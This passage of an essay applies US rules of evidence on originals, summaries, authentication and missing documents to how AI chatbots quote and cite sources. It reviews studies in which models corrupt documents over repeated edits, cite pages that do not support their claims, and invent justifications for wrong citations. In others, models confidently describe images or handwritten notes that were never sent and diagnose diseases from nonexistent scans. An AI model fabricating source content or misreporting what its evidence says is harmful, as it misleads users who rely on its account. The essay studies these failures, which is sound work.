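| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 71.5 |

Across all 19 models, the average loss was about half, though 17 of them finished with almost no loss on Python code. Round trips that lost at least ten points accounted for about 80 percent of the total loss, so a user who checked one good edit would learn little about the next. Weaker models more often deleted content, which is usually easier to notice than the corruption that stronger models tended to introduce.

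When Laban and colleagues gave four GPT models tools for reading files, writing files and running code, the models' scores after 20 interactions fell by about six points on average. GPT-5.4 went from 71.5 to 68.3. But the models often wrote files out themselves instead of using code to copy text. GPT-5.1 did this in 81 percent of cases and used code alone in 15 percent, and even GPT-5.4 wrote files out about half the time. The researchers had also excluded tasks that a short program could do. For both reasons, the result is weak evidence against using software to extract quotations.

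DELEGATE-52 is a weak test of plain quotation for other reasons too. No task requires an exact passage, and answers are scored by meaning. In a recipe, 0.2 kg of butter counts the same as 200 g, although a quotation that made this change would be wrong. A low score might come from a bad currency conversion rather than bad copying, and the researchers can't tell which half of a round trip caused it. In Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, the researchers call the benchmark a stress test and caution that their simple tool setup does not represent commercial systems, which may check their own work.

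The study is relevant to any system that repeatedly rewrites a document it is supposed to preserve. If a chatbot edits a lease 20 times and then quotes the notice clause word for word from its latest version, it may be repeating an error it introduced while editing. Developers can avoid this by keeping the original file unchanged and taking every quotation from it.

### Letting software do the copying

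It follows from the legal comparison that when the exact wording matters, the model should choose the passage and ordinary software should copy it. The model might return the positions where the notice clause begins and ends, and the program would insert those characters into the answer. Training models to quote well may also help, but a model that generates the quotation itself can still introduce errors.

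Rule 1005 suggests an alternative for developers who let the model write the quotation. A program can compare the quotation with the file, character by character, and reject it if it doesn't match. This would catch "thirty" in a quotation of a clause that reads "sixty". But it might miss an error in a very short quotation. If the lease gives the landlord thirty days to make repairs, the words "thirty days" appear in the file, and the program would accept them as support for the wrong notice period. Checking a whole sentence together with its clause number is safer.

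Canada's test applies to the steps before a document reaches the model. Even a perfect extraction from a badly scanned file reproduces the scanner's errors, so a developer has to test the scanning, storage and search software as well as the model. The Canadian critic's complaint is a reason to run those tests rather than assume the software would pass.

The model still has to choose what to quote. Zhang and colleagues tested a simple program that found where the model's output matched the source and then copied the longest matching continuation. The program got only 12.4 percent of the passages from scientific papers right, because it could not reliably identify where the requested text began and ended. Even an exact quotation may not support the claim beside it.

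Fair selection is harder still, because a chatbot's user has no opponent to invoke Rule 106. A developer can partly compensate by showing the whole clause, linking to the surrounding page, and including any clause that the quoted one refers to. Software can follow a reference such as "Subject to clause 14", but it is much less likely to detect that a letter the parties signed a month later changed the notice period. If the answer omits that letter, the user will read an exact quotation of a term that no longer applies.

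## Summaries and citations

Suppose a tenants' association accuses a landlord of shortening the notice period across its 3,000 leases. The landlord wants to prove that nearly all of them still give sixty days, but there are too many for a jury to read. Rule 1006 lets the landlord offer a table with one row per lease. *Rule 1006*, a web page on the rule's history, reproduces the original drafters' view that a summary is "the only practicable means" of getting such material to a judge and jury.

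### What Rule 1006 requires

The current text of Rule 1006, in effect since December 2024, covers a "summary, chart, or calculation" offered to prove the contents of documents too voluminous for the court to examine conveniently. A single ten-page lease doesn't qualify, so a party who wants to prove its terms still has to produce it under Rule 1002.

The underlying documents must also be admissible, so the landlord can't use a table to bring in letters that the judge would exclude as hearsay. But the leases themselves don't have to be in evidence. According to the Judicial Conference of the United States' *Report of the Judicial Conference Committee on Rules of Practice and Procedure* (2023), some courts refused a summary unless all of the underlying material was already in evidence, and others refused it if any of the material was. The amended rule rejects both positions.

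Some judges had also told juries that a Rule 1006 summary was "not evidence". The official note to *Rule 1006. Summaries to Prove Content* in the Federal Rules of Evidence forbids that instruction, because the rule exists to give the jury another way to learn what the documents contain. According to the note, in most cases the summary may be the only evidence about the documents that the jury examines.

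Because the jury may never see the leases, the landlord must let the tenants check the table against them by making the originals or duplicates available at a reasonable time and place. The judge can order the landlord to bring them to court and must ensure that the tenants have a fair opportunity to evaluate the table.

Finally, the table has to pass Rule 403, which allows a judge to exclude evidence if the risk of unfair prejudice or confusion substantially outweighs its value. According to the note, a summary might fail if, for example, it does not accurately reflect the documents or is "argumentative". A column headed "Generous to tenants?" would be argumentative because it favors the landlord, while one headed "Notice period" would only list what the leases contain.

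### Illustrative aids under Rule 107

Federal Rule of Evidence 107, which took effect on the same day, governs illustrative aids. The note to the rule defines one as a presentation that a party offers "not as evidence" but to help the jury understand the evidence. If the leases are already in evidence and the landlord's lawyer draws a bar chart of them during closing argument, the chart is an illustrative aid. The same chart would fall under Rule 1006 if the landlord offered it to prove what the leases contain.

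A judge can allow an illustrative aid unless its dangers substantially outweigh its usefulness. Because an aid isn't evidence, jurors ordinarily can't take it with them when they deliberate. The drafters had wanted to require parties to show each other their aids in advance, but dropped this after practising lawyers called it burdensome. Mondaq's *Proposed Amendments to Federal Rules of Evidence Leave Much Uncertain* points out that only the note explains what an illustrative aid is, so the line between an aid and a summary may remain hard to draw.

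### Requirements for a model's summary

These conditions suggest four requirements for a chatbot that summarises documents. The requirements are inferences from the law, and some go beyond it.

1. **A reason to summarise.** If a user asks for the notice period in one lease, the model should quote the clause. A summary makes sense when the user can't reasonably read everything.
2. **A pointer to the exact passage.** Rule 1006 doesn't require this, because opposing lawyers have time and staff to search the documents. A chatbot's user may have a minute, so each claim needs a page or clause number.
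3. **A source the reader can open.** A dead link fails this test, and so does a reference to a file that only the developer can see.
4. **No argument presented as content.** "The lease requires sixty days" is content. "The notice period is unusually harsh" is an opinion, and the wording should make that clear.

The admissibility condition has a looser counterpart for AI models. Summarizing a claim does not make it more reliable, so a model that draws on anonymous forum posts should identify them as such.

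Whether an answer serves as evidence or as an aid depends on what the user does with it. Someone who has read the lease and wants help understanding it uses the answer as an aid, while someone who reads only the answer relies on it as evidence of what the lease contains. A chatbot usually can't detect whether the user has read the lease, so developers should design for users who read only the answer.

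### Working links and unsupported claims

Models meet the requirement of an accessible source far better than the requirement of accuracy. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models as research agents, which search the web and write a report with citations. The researchers gave the agents 130 questions, used ordinary software to match each sentence with the pages it cited, and fetched those pages. They checked whether the link worked, whether the page was on the same topic as the sentence, and whether the page supported the facts in it. A language model made the last two judgments, after the researchers calibrated its fact-checking against 50 to 100 manual reviews.

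For the 11 commercial models, at least 94 percent of links worked and at least 80 percent of pages were on topic. But the pages supported only 39 percent of the claims for GPT-5 Mini, the lowest score, and 77 percent for Claude Opus 4.5, the highest. GPT-5.4's links worked 100.0 percent of the time, yet its cited pages supported only 47.7 percent of its claims.

Even with the best score, a reader still has a lot to check. If each citation had a 77 percent chance of being sound, and the errors were independent, all ten citations in a report would be sound only about 7 percent of the time ($0.77^{10} \approx 0.07$).

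Onweller and colleagues also varied how much research two of the models could do. A tool call is one use of an outside program, such as a web search.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4: claims supported | Claude Opus 4.6: claims supported |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

They report an average fall of about 42 percent across two models, but the declines were very different, at 62 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and 22 for Claude Opus 4.6. They attribute the fall to information overload: the more pages a model has read, the more likely it is to confuse them.

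The scoring method may explain part of the decline. The grader compared each sentence with one cited page at a time, so a sentence that combined facts from two pages and cited both could fail twice, even if it was correct. Agents that read more pages may well write more sentences like that. The software also applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, including any that were the model's own commentary. And the grader marked a claim as unsupported if the page did not mention it, so a low score doesn't mean the claims were false.

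A cited page is useless for checking a claim it doesn't mention. Rule 1006 requires a party offering a summary to make the originals available, on the assumption that an opponent will read them. But a chatbot's user may take a working link to a relevant page as a sign that someone has already read it.

### Right answers with the wrong evidence

A model can also read a document correctly and cite the wrong part of it. *CiteVQA* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) asked 20 models 1,897 questions about 711 PDF files averaging about 41 pages. Each model had to answer and give the coordinates of a box around the paragraph, table or figure that supported its answer. The researchers determined which evidence was essential by covering up one element at a time and checking whether a strong model could still answer.

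The strict score in this table is the share of questions on which both the answer and the evidence were good enough:

| Model | Answer score (out of 100) | Strict score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86.1 | 76.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 84.5 | 65.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 87.1 | 59.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 72.3 | 22.5% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 85.9 | 17.5% |

The difference between the two columns only approximates the share of correct answers with bad evidence, because the answer score is an average mark. But it shows how little you can infer about a citation from a good answer. GPT-5.4 had the best answers of all 20 models but came 17 points behind Gemini 3.1 Pro when the evidence was also scored.

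One possible explanation is that the models answered from memory and then looked for something to cite. Ma and colleagues made this less likely by discarding every question that Qwen3-VL-235B could answer without the document, although other models may have known some of the remaining answers. Badly drawn boxes around the right passage accounted for only 1 to 5 percent of failures, while citations to the wrong page or element accounted for 35 to 52 percent.

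Liu, Zhang and Xiao (2026), in *Evidence Attribution in Visual Document Understanding without Coordinates or Region Labels*, suspected that the coordinates were the problem. They had six open models answer 719 of the questions and quote their evidence instead of giving coordinates. A separate program then matched each quotation to a place on the page. The models gave inadequate evidence for 82 to 97 percent of their correct answers when they used coordinates, and for 39 to 65 percent when they used quotations.

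So the original test understated how well these models could identify their evidence, at least in words. But even the best of them lacked adequate evidence for more than a third of its correct answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro's high score shows that a model can learn to use coordinates.

In a control experiment, however, Liu and colleagues gave the matching program only the question and the model's answer. For three of the six models, it found the evidence more often than it had with the quotation. A program can therefore find a supporting passage after the model has written its answer. A reader can use that passage to check the answer, but finding it doesn't show that the model relied on it.

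The matching program also assigned a location to every quotation, even an invented one, so a reader would see a plausible paragraph highlighted beside words that appear nowhere in the document. Checking each quotation against the file, as Rule 1005 suggests for copies, would catch many invented quotations.

More citations are not necessarily better either. Liu and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-VL-8B, to quote better evidence, and its strict score rose from 22.4 to 33.8 percent. But it also cited 4.6 passages per answer instead of 2.1, and when the researchers cut its citations back to the original number, it found no more of the essential evidence than before training.

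### Can a model check a citation?

Developers could use a second model to check whether each citation supports its claim, much as an opposing lawyer would. Legal citations make a good test because they often give an exact page. Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, took real citations from US court opinions and legal briefs and introduced errors. The easy version cited an unrelated case, while the hard version cited the right case but the wrong page. The checker received the paragraph containing the citation and the text of the cited page, so it didn't have to look anything up.

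Verma tested 14 configurations of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models. They caught 93 to 100 percent of the citations to unrelated cases, but only 37 to 61 percent of the wrong page citations in court opinions and 52 to 83 percent of those in briefs.

In one example, a court had quoted a statement that securities disclosures "must be analyzed in context". Verma changed the page number so that the citation led to a passage about competition among Atlantic City casinos. GPT-5 accepted the citation and incorrectly wrote that the page "explicitly says" something very similar. It invented this kind of justification for about two-thirds of the wrong pages it accepted. A lawyer who read only the justification would have no reason to doubt the citation.

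False alarms also limit a checker's usefulness. With extended reasoning, GPT-5.4 caught 59.8 percent of the wrong-page citations in court opinions and wrongly flagged 13.1 percent of the valid ones. Suppose a document has 100 citations, ten of them to the wrong page. At those rates, the checker would catch about six of the ten and wrongly flag about 12 of the 90 valid ones, so two-thirds of its warnings would be mistaken. With a stricter prompt, which told the model to look for quoted words and not to accept a page merely because it was on topic, the checker would catch about seven but wrongly flag about 18.

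These errors are artificial, and some of the substituted pages may have supported the claim by chance. Three legal analysts who labelled a small sample agreed with Verma's labels 84 to 88 percent of the time. The models may therefore be somewhat better than the figures suggest.

A simple text search can catch some wrong page citations without a language model. When GPT-5 accepted a wrong page for a citation that included a quotation, the quoted words were missing from that page 92 percent of the time. Paraphrased claims are harder to check, and for those a developer still needs a person or a better model.

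Verma's results also affect how far to trust the other three studies, since all three used language models as graders. A grader that accepts a page because it is on topic would make the cited reports look more accurate than they are. The strict scoring of sentences with several sources has the opposite effect, and nobody has measured which effect is larger. All four studies tested models older than the leading ones of December 2026.

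### AI output as courtroom evidence

Draft Rule 707 would apply when a party offers an AI system's output as proof without an expert witness, if a person giving the same evidence would have to qualify as an expert. It would cover, for example, a facial recognition match that a police officer obtained by pressing a button. The party would have to show that the output helps the jury, is based on sufficient data, and comes from reliable methods, reliably applied.

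The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules published an earlier version for comment in August 2025. Commenters disagreed about whether courts needed the rule yet, and most thought its term "machine-generated" was too broad. The revised draft refers to artificial intelligence instead and would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system works. In May 2026 the committee held it back so technology experts could examine it at the fall meeting. According to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*, officials are "inching toward mothballing" the project. Ontario is going ahead with its own civil rules on AI-generated evidence. *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* (Wilbur, 2026) reported that the text was due in November.

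Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, would use the hearsay rule instead. *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Solum, 2026) reprints the abstract of Bellin's forthcoming article. Bellin notes that no evidence rule directly stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit. If a neighbour had told the officer the same thing, the testimony would generally be hearsay. Bellin would extend the definition of hearsay to statements by AI, and courts could then use the existing framework to decide which ones to admit.

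Courts exclude an absent neighbour's statement because the other side can't question the neighbour. The committee had doubted that hearsay law fits AI systems, because its remedy is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine an AI system, but the same is true of the absent neighbour. The stronger form of the objection is that a party can often cure a hearsay problem by calling the neighbour to testify, which isn't possible with ChatGPT.

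Neither proposal covers whether a model has reported a document faithfully. If the landlord offers a chatbot's account of one lease to prove its terms, the account is secondary evidence and Rule 1002 already requires the lease. If a chatbot compiles the table of 3,000 leases, the landlord has to satisfy Rule 1006 and let the tenants inspect the leases. Draft Rule 707 would probably not apply to that table, because reading a notice period from a lease takes no expertise. This is an inference from the wording of the rules, and no court has decided the question.

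## When the original is missing

A landlord who cannot produce a lease may still be able to prove its terms, but he first has to explain where it is. Rule 1004(d) excuses a party from producing the original of a document that hardly matters to the case. The rule's other three exceptions apply to more important documents.

### Lost, out of reach or in the opponent's hands

Rule 1004(a) allows other evidence of a document's content when all the originals are lost or destroyed, unless the proponent lost or destroyed them in bad faith. If a landlord and a tenant each kept a signed copy of the lease, both copies are originals, so a fire that destroys the landlord's copy does not satisfy the rule by itself.

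Courts don't treat carelessness as bad faith. Miller's textbook chapter cites cases in which they excused parties from producing the original after those parties had negligently destroyed documents, erased tapes in the ordinary course of business, or copied a tape by a method they knew would ruin it. But if the landlord gets a friend to burn the lease, the House committee that reviewed the rule intended courts to treat that as the landlord's own bad faith, according to the notes in the U.S. Code.

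Rule 1004(b) covers an original that no available court process can obtain. In *Allegra v. Bowen* (1987), a woman applying for disability insurance said that her childhood doctor in Italy had diagnosed muscular dystrophy. The clinical records were still in Italy, so a federal court let her rely on a physician's sworn letter. The Advisory Committee on Evidence's first draft would also have required a party to try any other reasonable means. The final version is limited to court process, though Miller reports that courts still expect a diligent effort.

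Rule 1004(c) lets a proponent use other evidence of a document's contents if the opponent controls the original, knew that its contents would be at issue, and still does not produce it. In *United States v. Cuesta* (2007), prosecutors had to prove that a driver was under age. He refused to produce his driver's licence, so the ranger who had arrested him testified to the date of birth on it. Notice that the contents will be at issue gives the opponent a chance to keep out the weaker evidence by producing the original, but does not force the opponent to do so.

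### Why the federal rules do not rank substitutes

Once a court accepts one of these excuses, the proponent may use any kind of secondary evidence. The landlord can call a witness to recite the lease from memory even if the landlord has a handwritten copy.

The drafters knew it was odd not to rank the substitutes for a missing original. In an early memorandum, they conceded that logic probably favoured a ranking, since a handwritten copy is more accurate than the testimony of someone who once read the document. They drafted a rule that preferred an exact copy and allowed other evidence only if no such copy was conveniently available. They left it out because a full ranking would have been complicated and, they thought, mostly unnecessary. A party normally wants to present its most convincing evidence, and an opponent who finds a better copy can show it to the jury.

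Public records are the exception, because Rule 1005 accepts other evidence only if reasonable diligence can't obtain a certified or compared copy.

### Seiler v. Lucasfilm

Lee Seiler, a graphic artist, sued George Lucas and others over the Imperial Walkers, the giant walking machines in *The Empire Strikes Back*. Seiler said they were copies of his creatures, the Garthian Striders, which he claimed to have published in 1976 and 1977. The film came out in May 1980, and Seiler first registered his copyright in 1981. The drawings he deposited were "reconstructions" of the earlier ones. He had no originals and could not find any independent person who had owned a copy before the film.

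Seiler wanted to show the jury enlarged comparisons in his opening statement, so the trial judge first held a seven-day hearing on whether he could use the reconstructions. In *Seiler v. Lucasfilm, Ltd*, Orrick (1984) did not believe Seiler's account of the loss. Seiler said that water had ruined his artwork in the summer of 1979, when he was storing it in cardboard boxes under a dome-shaped house in California, but he could not explain where the water had come from. He put the number of boxes at about 140, and his wife put it at 30 to 50. Halfway through the hearing, he said he remembered saving 100 boxes. Ten boxes of his wife's belongings, stored in the same place, had stayed dry. She said she had rescued two plans, which showed the two designs in the lawsuit, and had baked them to dry them out.

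Orrick found that Seiler had destroyed or withheld the originals in bad faith and had fabricated some of his other evidence. Seiler therefore could not rely on Rule 1004(a), and without the reconstructions he had no admissible proof, so he lost without a trial.

In *Lee M. Seiler, Plaintiff-appellant, v. Lucasfilm, Ltd*, Judge Farris (1987), writing for a federal appeals court, upheld the decision. Seiler argued that the original document rule covers words and numbers, not pictures. The court replied that his drawings were the "equivalent" of words, because a copyright claim depends on exactly what a drawing contains, much as a contract claim depends on exact terms. Seiler also argued that a jury should decide whether the reconstructions were accurate. Farris answered that a jury reaches that question only after the judge admits the evidence. The reconstructions would have been admissible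 if Seiler had shown that the originals were lost innocently.

Bad faith therefore decided the case, but the court also explained why reconstructions are dangerous. Seiler made his four to seven years after the supposed originals and after the film's release. Farris noted that the film might have tainted them "even if unintentionally". An honest artist who had watched the film could give a redrawn creature the film's legs and sincerely believe that he remembered them, and the jury would then be comparing the film partly with details taken from it.

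The ruling is open to a reasonable objection, because the real dispute was whether the Striders existed before the film, and Rule 1008 leaves it to the jury to decide whether an original ever existed. Lucas's lawyers avoided this problem by conceding that there had been originals, but said that Seiler drew them after seeing material from the film and then hid them to conceal the date. The judge accepted that framing and so settled the central question himself. The drafters had warned of a similar danger, that a judge could decide a contract never existed and the plaintiff would lose before a jury heard the case. The fabricated evidence makes the result in *Seiler* easier to defend than it would be against an honest artist who kept poor records.

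### Memory, notes and personal knowledge

If the landlord's lease did burn by accident, his witness may testify about what it said, but other rules limit her testimony. Rule 602 requires enough evidence for a jury to find that she has personal knowledge of what she describes. An employee who read the lease before the fire can meet that requirement. A colleague who has seen only the firm's standard form can't testify to what the lease said, though he may be able to testify that the firm routinely used that form. The jury could then infer what this lease probably said, but he can't present that inference as a recollection.

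Suppose the employee read the lease but can't recall the notice period. The landlord's lawyer may show her an old email to refresh her memory. If it helps her remember, she testifies from memory rather than reading the email aloud. Rule 612, which covers writings used this way, lets the tenant's lawyer inspect the email, question her about it and show the jury the relevant parts.

The email may not help. If she wrote down the notice period on the day she read the lease, Rule 803(5) may allow her note to be read to the jury. She must have once known the notice period but no longer remember it well enough to testify fully and accurately. She must also have made or approved the note while her memory was fresh, and it must accurately reflect what she knew. Only the opposing party can offer the note itself as an exhibit, so jurors ordinarily just hear it read aloud. Rule 803(5) is an exception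 to the hearsay rule and does not excuse the missing lease, so the landlord must still satisfy Rule 1004.

### Questions about images that nobody sent

Models can give detailed accounts of files they never received. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 questions about images, ten in each of 20 categories, and sent them to models with no image attached. The models included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. On average, the models confidently answered as though they had an image more than 60 percent of the time.

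The examples closest to a missing lease involved text. When the researchers asked for a transcription of a handwritten note but supplied none, Gemini 3 Pro fabricated a reminder to check the expiration date on some milk, and a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro fabricated an apology.

The 60 percent figure may somewhat overstate how often models invent details. GPT-5 graded the answers, and the researchers counted every reply that neither mentioned a missing image nor expressed uncertainty, which would include confident answers in general terms. The four models named above all date from 2025, so the figure may not hold for newer ones.

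When the researchers gave the models a common instruction, to base their statements on "the visual evidence in the data", the rate rose in all but one of them, and most reached 90 to 100 percent. "Answer only from the document" is an obvious instruction for anyone trying to improve source fidelity, but it presupposes that there is a document. Jeripity Venkata found that such an instruction worked almost perfectly when a source was present. Asadi and colleagues' results suggest that it could backfire when the source is missing, though they tested images, not text files.

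The models noticed the missing image more often in ordinary chat apps than through developers' programming interfaces. But adding the line "Number of attachments: 1" to the message made them overlook the missing image in the apps about as often as they did through the interfaces. A failed upload could leave the same kind of line in a message.

Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose nonexistent medical images, 200 times for each of five image types. "Normal" was among the most common single answers, but overall the model diagnosed diseases much more often, including heart attacks and skin cancers that need urgent treatment.

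Models can also answer correctly without the image, which makes the failure harder to notice. Asadi and colleagues measured this with a ratio:

$$\text{mirage score} = \frac{\text{accuracy without images}}{\text{accuracy with images}}$$

On MMMU-Pro, a test of university subjects, GPT-5.1 answered 829 of 1,730 questions (47.9 percent) correctly without images and 76.0 percent with them. Its mirage score, the first percentage divided by the second, was 63 percent. The average score across four models and six tests was 70 to 80 percent. Some of this is luck, since the MMMU-Pro questions had four options and random guessing would get 25 percent right, producing a mirage score of about 33 percent.

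GPT-5.1 did worse on all three tests when the researchers told it that the image was missing and asked it to guess. The researchers think that a model acting as though it has an image uses hidden patterns in the questions that it doesn't use when it knows it is guessing. The instruction to guess also asked for reasons, so knowing that the image was missing may not explain the whole drop. A developer who chose between the two prompts by test score alone would pick the one that doesn't mention the missing image.

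A blank file can cause a similar problem. *Probing Vision-Language Understanding through the Visual Entailment Task* (2025) reports a test that replaced every picture with a solid black image. The model still described a person washing dishes at a sink, and its overall performance fell only slightly.

It is harder to tell whether a model used a file that did arrive. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) compared models' answers with and without the image, and labelled an answer suspect if the model gave the same answer in similar words both times. They then trained simple classifiers to predict the label from a model's internal activity. On matched pairs of radiology answers, where guessing would be right half the time, a standard classifier was right 75 percent of the time for Ovis2.5-2B and 72 percent for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 vision model. The label is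 only a proxy, since a model might use an X-ray properly and still reach the answer it would have guessed without it. Ben-Levi and colleagues suggest that some suspect answers come from habits of language and others from a false internal picture, but they leave the causes for later work to establish.

### Explaining the absence before offering a substitute

What follows is inference from the legal rules and the image tests. Rule 1004 requires the proponent to account for the missing original before offering anything else, and a chatbot can follow the same order. If the lease fails to load, the model should report that and ask for it again. The user probably has the file, and uploading it again is much easier than getting medical records from Italy.

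If the user can't supply the lease, the model can still help, as long as it makes clear what its answer is based on. Like the colleague who knows only the standard form, it can honestly say, "I haven't seen your lease, but leases like this often require thirty days." If it said, "Your lease requires thirty days," it would be claiming personal knowledge it lacks.

*Seiler* is a reason to be especially careful with requests to recreate a lost document. Suppose a tenant says that her landlord is cheating her and that she remembers the clause specifying sixty days, then asks the model to reconstruct it. The model may combine other people's leases with her account of the dispute, and the result will look like independent support for her. This can happen even when everyone acts in good faith. The model can draft a sample clause, but it should label the clause as a sample.

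Rule 612 is a poor fit for models. An email might revive the memory of a witness who read the lease, but a model that never received the lease has no memory of it to revive, so a hint would just supply the answer. Rule 803(5) is more useful. In a long conversation, the lease may drop out of the model's input while the model's earlier summary of it remains. Like the employee who wrote the note, the model wrote its summary while it had the text. The model can use the summary, but should tell the user that it is doing so and that the summary may contain mistakes.

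When a document is truncated, the model should answer from the pages it has and identify the missing part. The model can't always detect that pages are missing, but the software often can. If the software detects that it passed on only 25 of a lease's 40 pages, it can add that fact to the model's input. It can also stop a request whose attachment failed to load. Since models so often failed to notice missing images, developers shouldn't rely on the model alone to detect missing material.

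Sometimes a user supplies a whole document that doesn't contain what they asked for. The benchmarks FaithEval and FutureBench include this case. If a lease has no notice clause, the model should report that before it mentions the usual notice period. Local law may set a period instead, but the answer should name that law as a separate source.

A failed search needs similar care, because "the search found nothing" can mean two things. If the search tool timed out, nobody has looked for the notice clause. If it ran properly and returned nothing, that is some evidence that the clause isn't there, though the tool may have used the wrong search terms. The software should report to the model which of these happened, and the model should tell the user.

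Asadi and colleagues propose another safeguard, in which a program compares the model's answers with and without the file. They report that a system built on this idea, along with other cross-checks, eliminated invented readings in a companion study of heart imaging. For leases, matching answers would be ambiguous, because a model that answers "thirty" both times may not have used the lease, or the lease may really say thirty.

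Developers also have more reason than the drafters did to rank substitutes for a missing original. The drafters relied on each party's wish to convince the jury and on an opponent who could produce better evidence, but a chatbot's user usually has neither protection. A sensible ranking would put an exact copy first, then notes made from the document, then the model's memory of similar documents. The ranking need not apply when the document's contents barely matter, as with a routine email to a landlord.

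## When the document may be forged, mistaken or contradicted

Suppose a tenant moves out after giving thirty days' notice, and the landlord sues for another month's rent. He produces a signed lease that requires sixty days' notice, but the tenant says he replaced the page containing that clause. He also produces a letter he sent her in June, in which he wrote that she had broken a window. She agrees that he sent it but says the window was already broken when she moved in.

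The parties dispute whether the lease is genuine and whether the letter is true, but Rule 1002 covers only the wording of the documents, which neither side disputes.

### Genuineness, contents and truth

Rule 901 requires the proponent to produce "evidence sufficient to support a finding" that an item is what the proponent claims. This standard is low, and the landlord may meet it by testifying that he watched the tenant sign this page. The rule and its official notes, reprinted in the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Article IX. Authentication and Identification* (2011), give other examples. A letter's contents may show who wrote it if it mentions facts that only one person knew or answers an earlier letter. A document at least 20 years old also qualifies if nothing about its condition is suspicious and it was in a place where a genuine one would probably be.

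Under Rule 902, some documents, including newspapers and certified copies of public records, need no outside evidence that they are genuine, mainly because people seldom forge them. The other side can still argue that a particular document is fake.

The hearsay rule governs whether a document can be used to prove that its contents are true, and the jury decides whether to believe them. If the landlord offers his own letter to prove that the tenant broke the window, the letter is ordinarily hearsay, even if it is genuine. According to the notes, authentication "by no means assures admission", because hearsay and other objections may remain. The notice clause in the lease is not hearsay, because it creates a duty instead of reporting a fact.

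Proving what a document says is separate from proving that it is true. In a libel case, for example, the plaintiff has to prove exactly what an article said about her while arguing that it was false. Rule 1002 requires her to produce the article. The hearsay rule does not exclude it, because she isn't offering it to prove what it asserts.

### Who decides

Before the jury sees the landlord's page, the judge asks only whether a reasonable jury could find it genuine, and he does not have to believe that it is. The jury then reads the page and decides whether it is genuine, so it may study the wording of a document that it ends up rejecting as a forgery.

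Rule 1008 similarly divides questions between judge and jury when the original is missing. The judge decides whether the proponent's excuse for offering secondary evidence is adequate, and the jury settles disputes about the document itself, such as whether it ever existed, and about its contents. According to the drafters' note in Justia's *Rule 1008* (2012), these disputes go beyond applying the original document rule and "into the merits of the controversy".

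Colin Miller (2014) sets his students two problems, based on real cases, that fall on opposite sides of this line. In one, landlord Andrew Klopman wants his insurer to cover a former tenant's lead paint claim. He says a basement flood destroyed the policy, and the insurer says it never issued one. Under Rule 1008, the judge decides whether the flood excuses Klopman from producing the policy, but the jury decides whether the policy ever existed.

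In the other problem, prosecutors accuse Gary Hermsdorf of billing for brand-name drugs while supplying generic ones. They have lost the drug labels and want to use an investigator's notes about them instead. Hermsdorf says the prosecutors lost the labels in bad faith. The judge settles that dispute, because it determines only whether the notes are admissible. If the judge admits them, the jury can still find that the investigator copied the labels incorrectly.

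Convincing AI fakes have led the federal rulemakers to consider a stricter test. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules had drafted but not approved a new Rule 901(c) by May, according to its *Meeting Agenda* (2026). Under the draft, a party who calls an item a deepfake would first have to offer enough evidence to support a finding that it is one. The party offering the item would then have to persuade the judge that it is probably genuine. Mondaq's *Federal Evidence Rulemaking on AI Hits Pause* notes that this is a higher standard than Rule 901 now sets. The committee scheduled a symposium for October 2026 on whether courts need the rule, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration*.

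### A party's own account of a document

Rule 1007 lets a party prove a document's contents through the opposing party's testimony, deposition or written statement, without explaining where the original is. If the landlord emailed that "the lease requires thirty days", the tenant can use the email against him. He can't use Rule 1007 to offer his own emails to support his version.

The rule comes from an 1840 English case, *Slatterie v. Pooley*, which also allowed spoken admissions. The federal drafters thought that went too far because someone has to remember what the party said about the document's contents. In their note, reprinted in Justia's *Rule 1007* (2012), they call the risk of inaccuracy "substantial". They followed McCormick's suggestion and accepted only the party's testimony and written statements. Spoken admissions can also be used, like any other secondary evidence, once a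 party has properly accounted for the missing original.

Miller gives the example of *Vigil v. Division of Child and Family Services*, a Utah case from 2005. A detective described magazines that officers had seized from David Vigil's house, and Vigil objected that nobody had produced them. The appeals court rejected the objection because Vigil had himself testified that he kept *Playboy* magazines there.

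The useful part of Rule 1007 for a chatbot, by inference from the law, is that it depends on who made a statement and against whom it is used. If a tenant has lost her lease but uploads her correspondence, the model should point out that the landlord himself wrote the email giving the period as thirty days. A summary that reports only "thirty days, according to an email" omits his authorship, which is what makes the email valuable. The rule gives the model no reason to prefer a user's description of a lease to the lease itself. If the user writes that the period is thirty days but the pasted lease reads "sixty", the model should report "sixty" and mention the discrepancy.

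### FutureBench

Lai and Huang found in *FutureBench* (November 2026) that telling a model to check a document, though a natural safeguard against false ones, can make matters much worse if the instruction also tells the model to rely mainly on that document.

They took 3,629 questions about news events from an existing dataset. Of these, 1,827 concern events between January 2020 and April 2024, before the training data of the tested models ended. The other 1,802 concern events from November 2024 to April 2026, after it ended. Google's Gemini 3 Flash wrote three news-style passages of similar length for each question:

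- A true passage supports the right answer.
- A false passage supports a plausible wrong answer.
- An insufficient passage contains neither answer.

One question is whom Joe Biden picked in December 2020 to lead the US health department. The right answer is Xavier Becerra, but the false passage names Julián Castro.

Each model first answered without a passage, which showed what it could answer unaided. It then answered with each passage under several prompts. The Baseline prompt tells the model to use both the passage and its own knowledge and, if they conflict, to give the answer it believes is correct. The Verify prompt tells the model to check whether the passage is sufficient and trustworthy, to use it as the "primary basis" for its decision, and to abstain if the passage is inadequate. Verify also allows the model to use its own knowledge to spot obvious contradictions.

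The table shows how often each model gave the false passage's answer:

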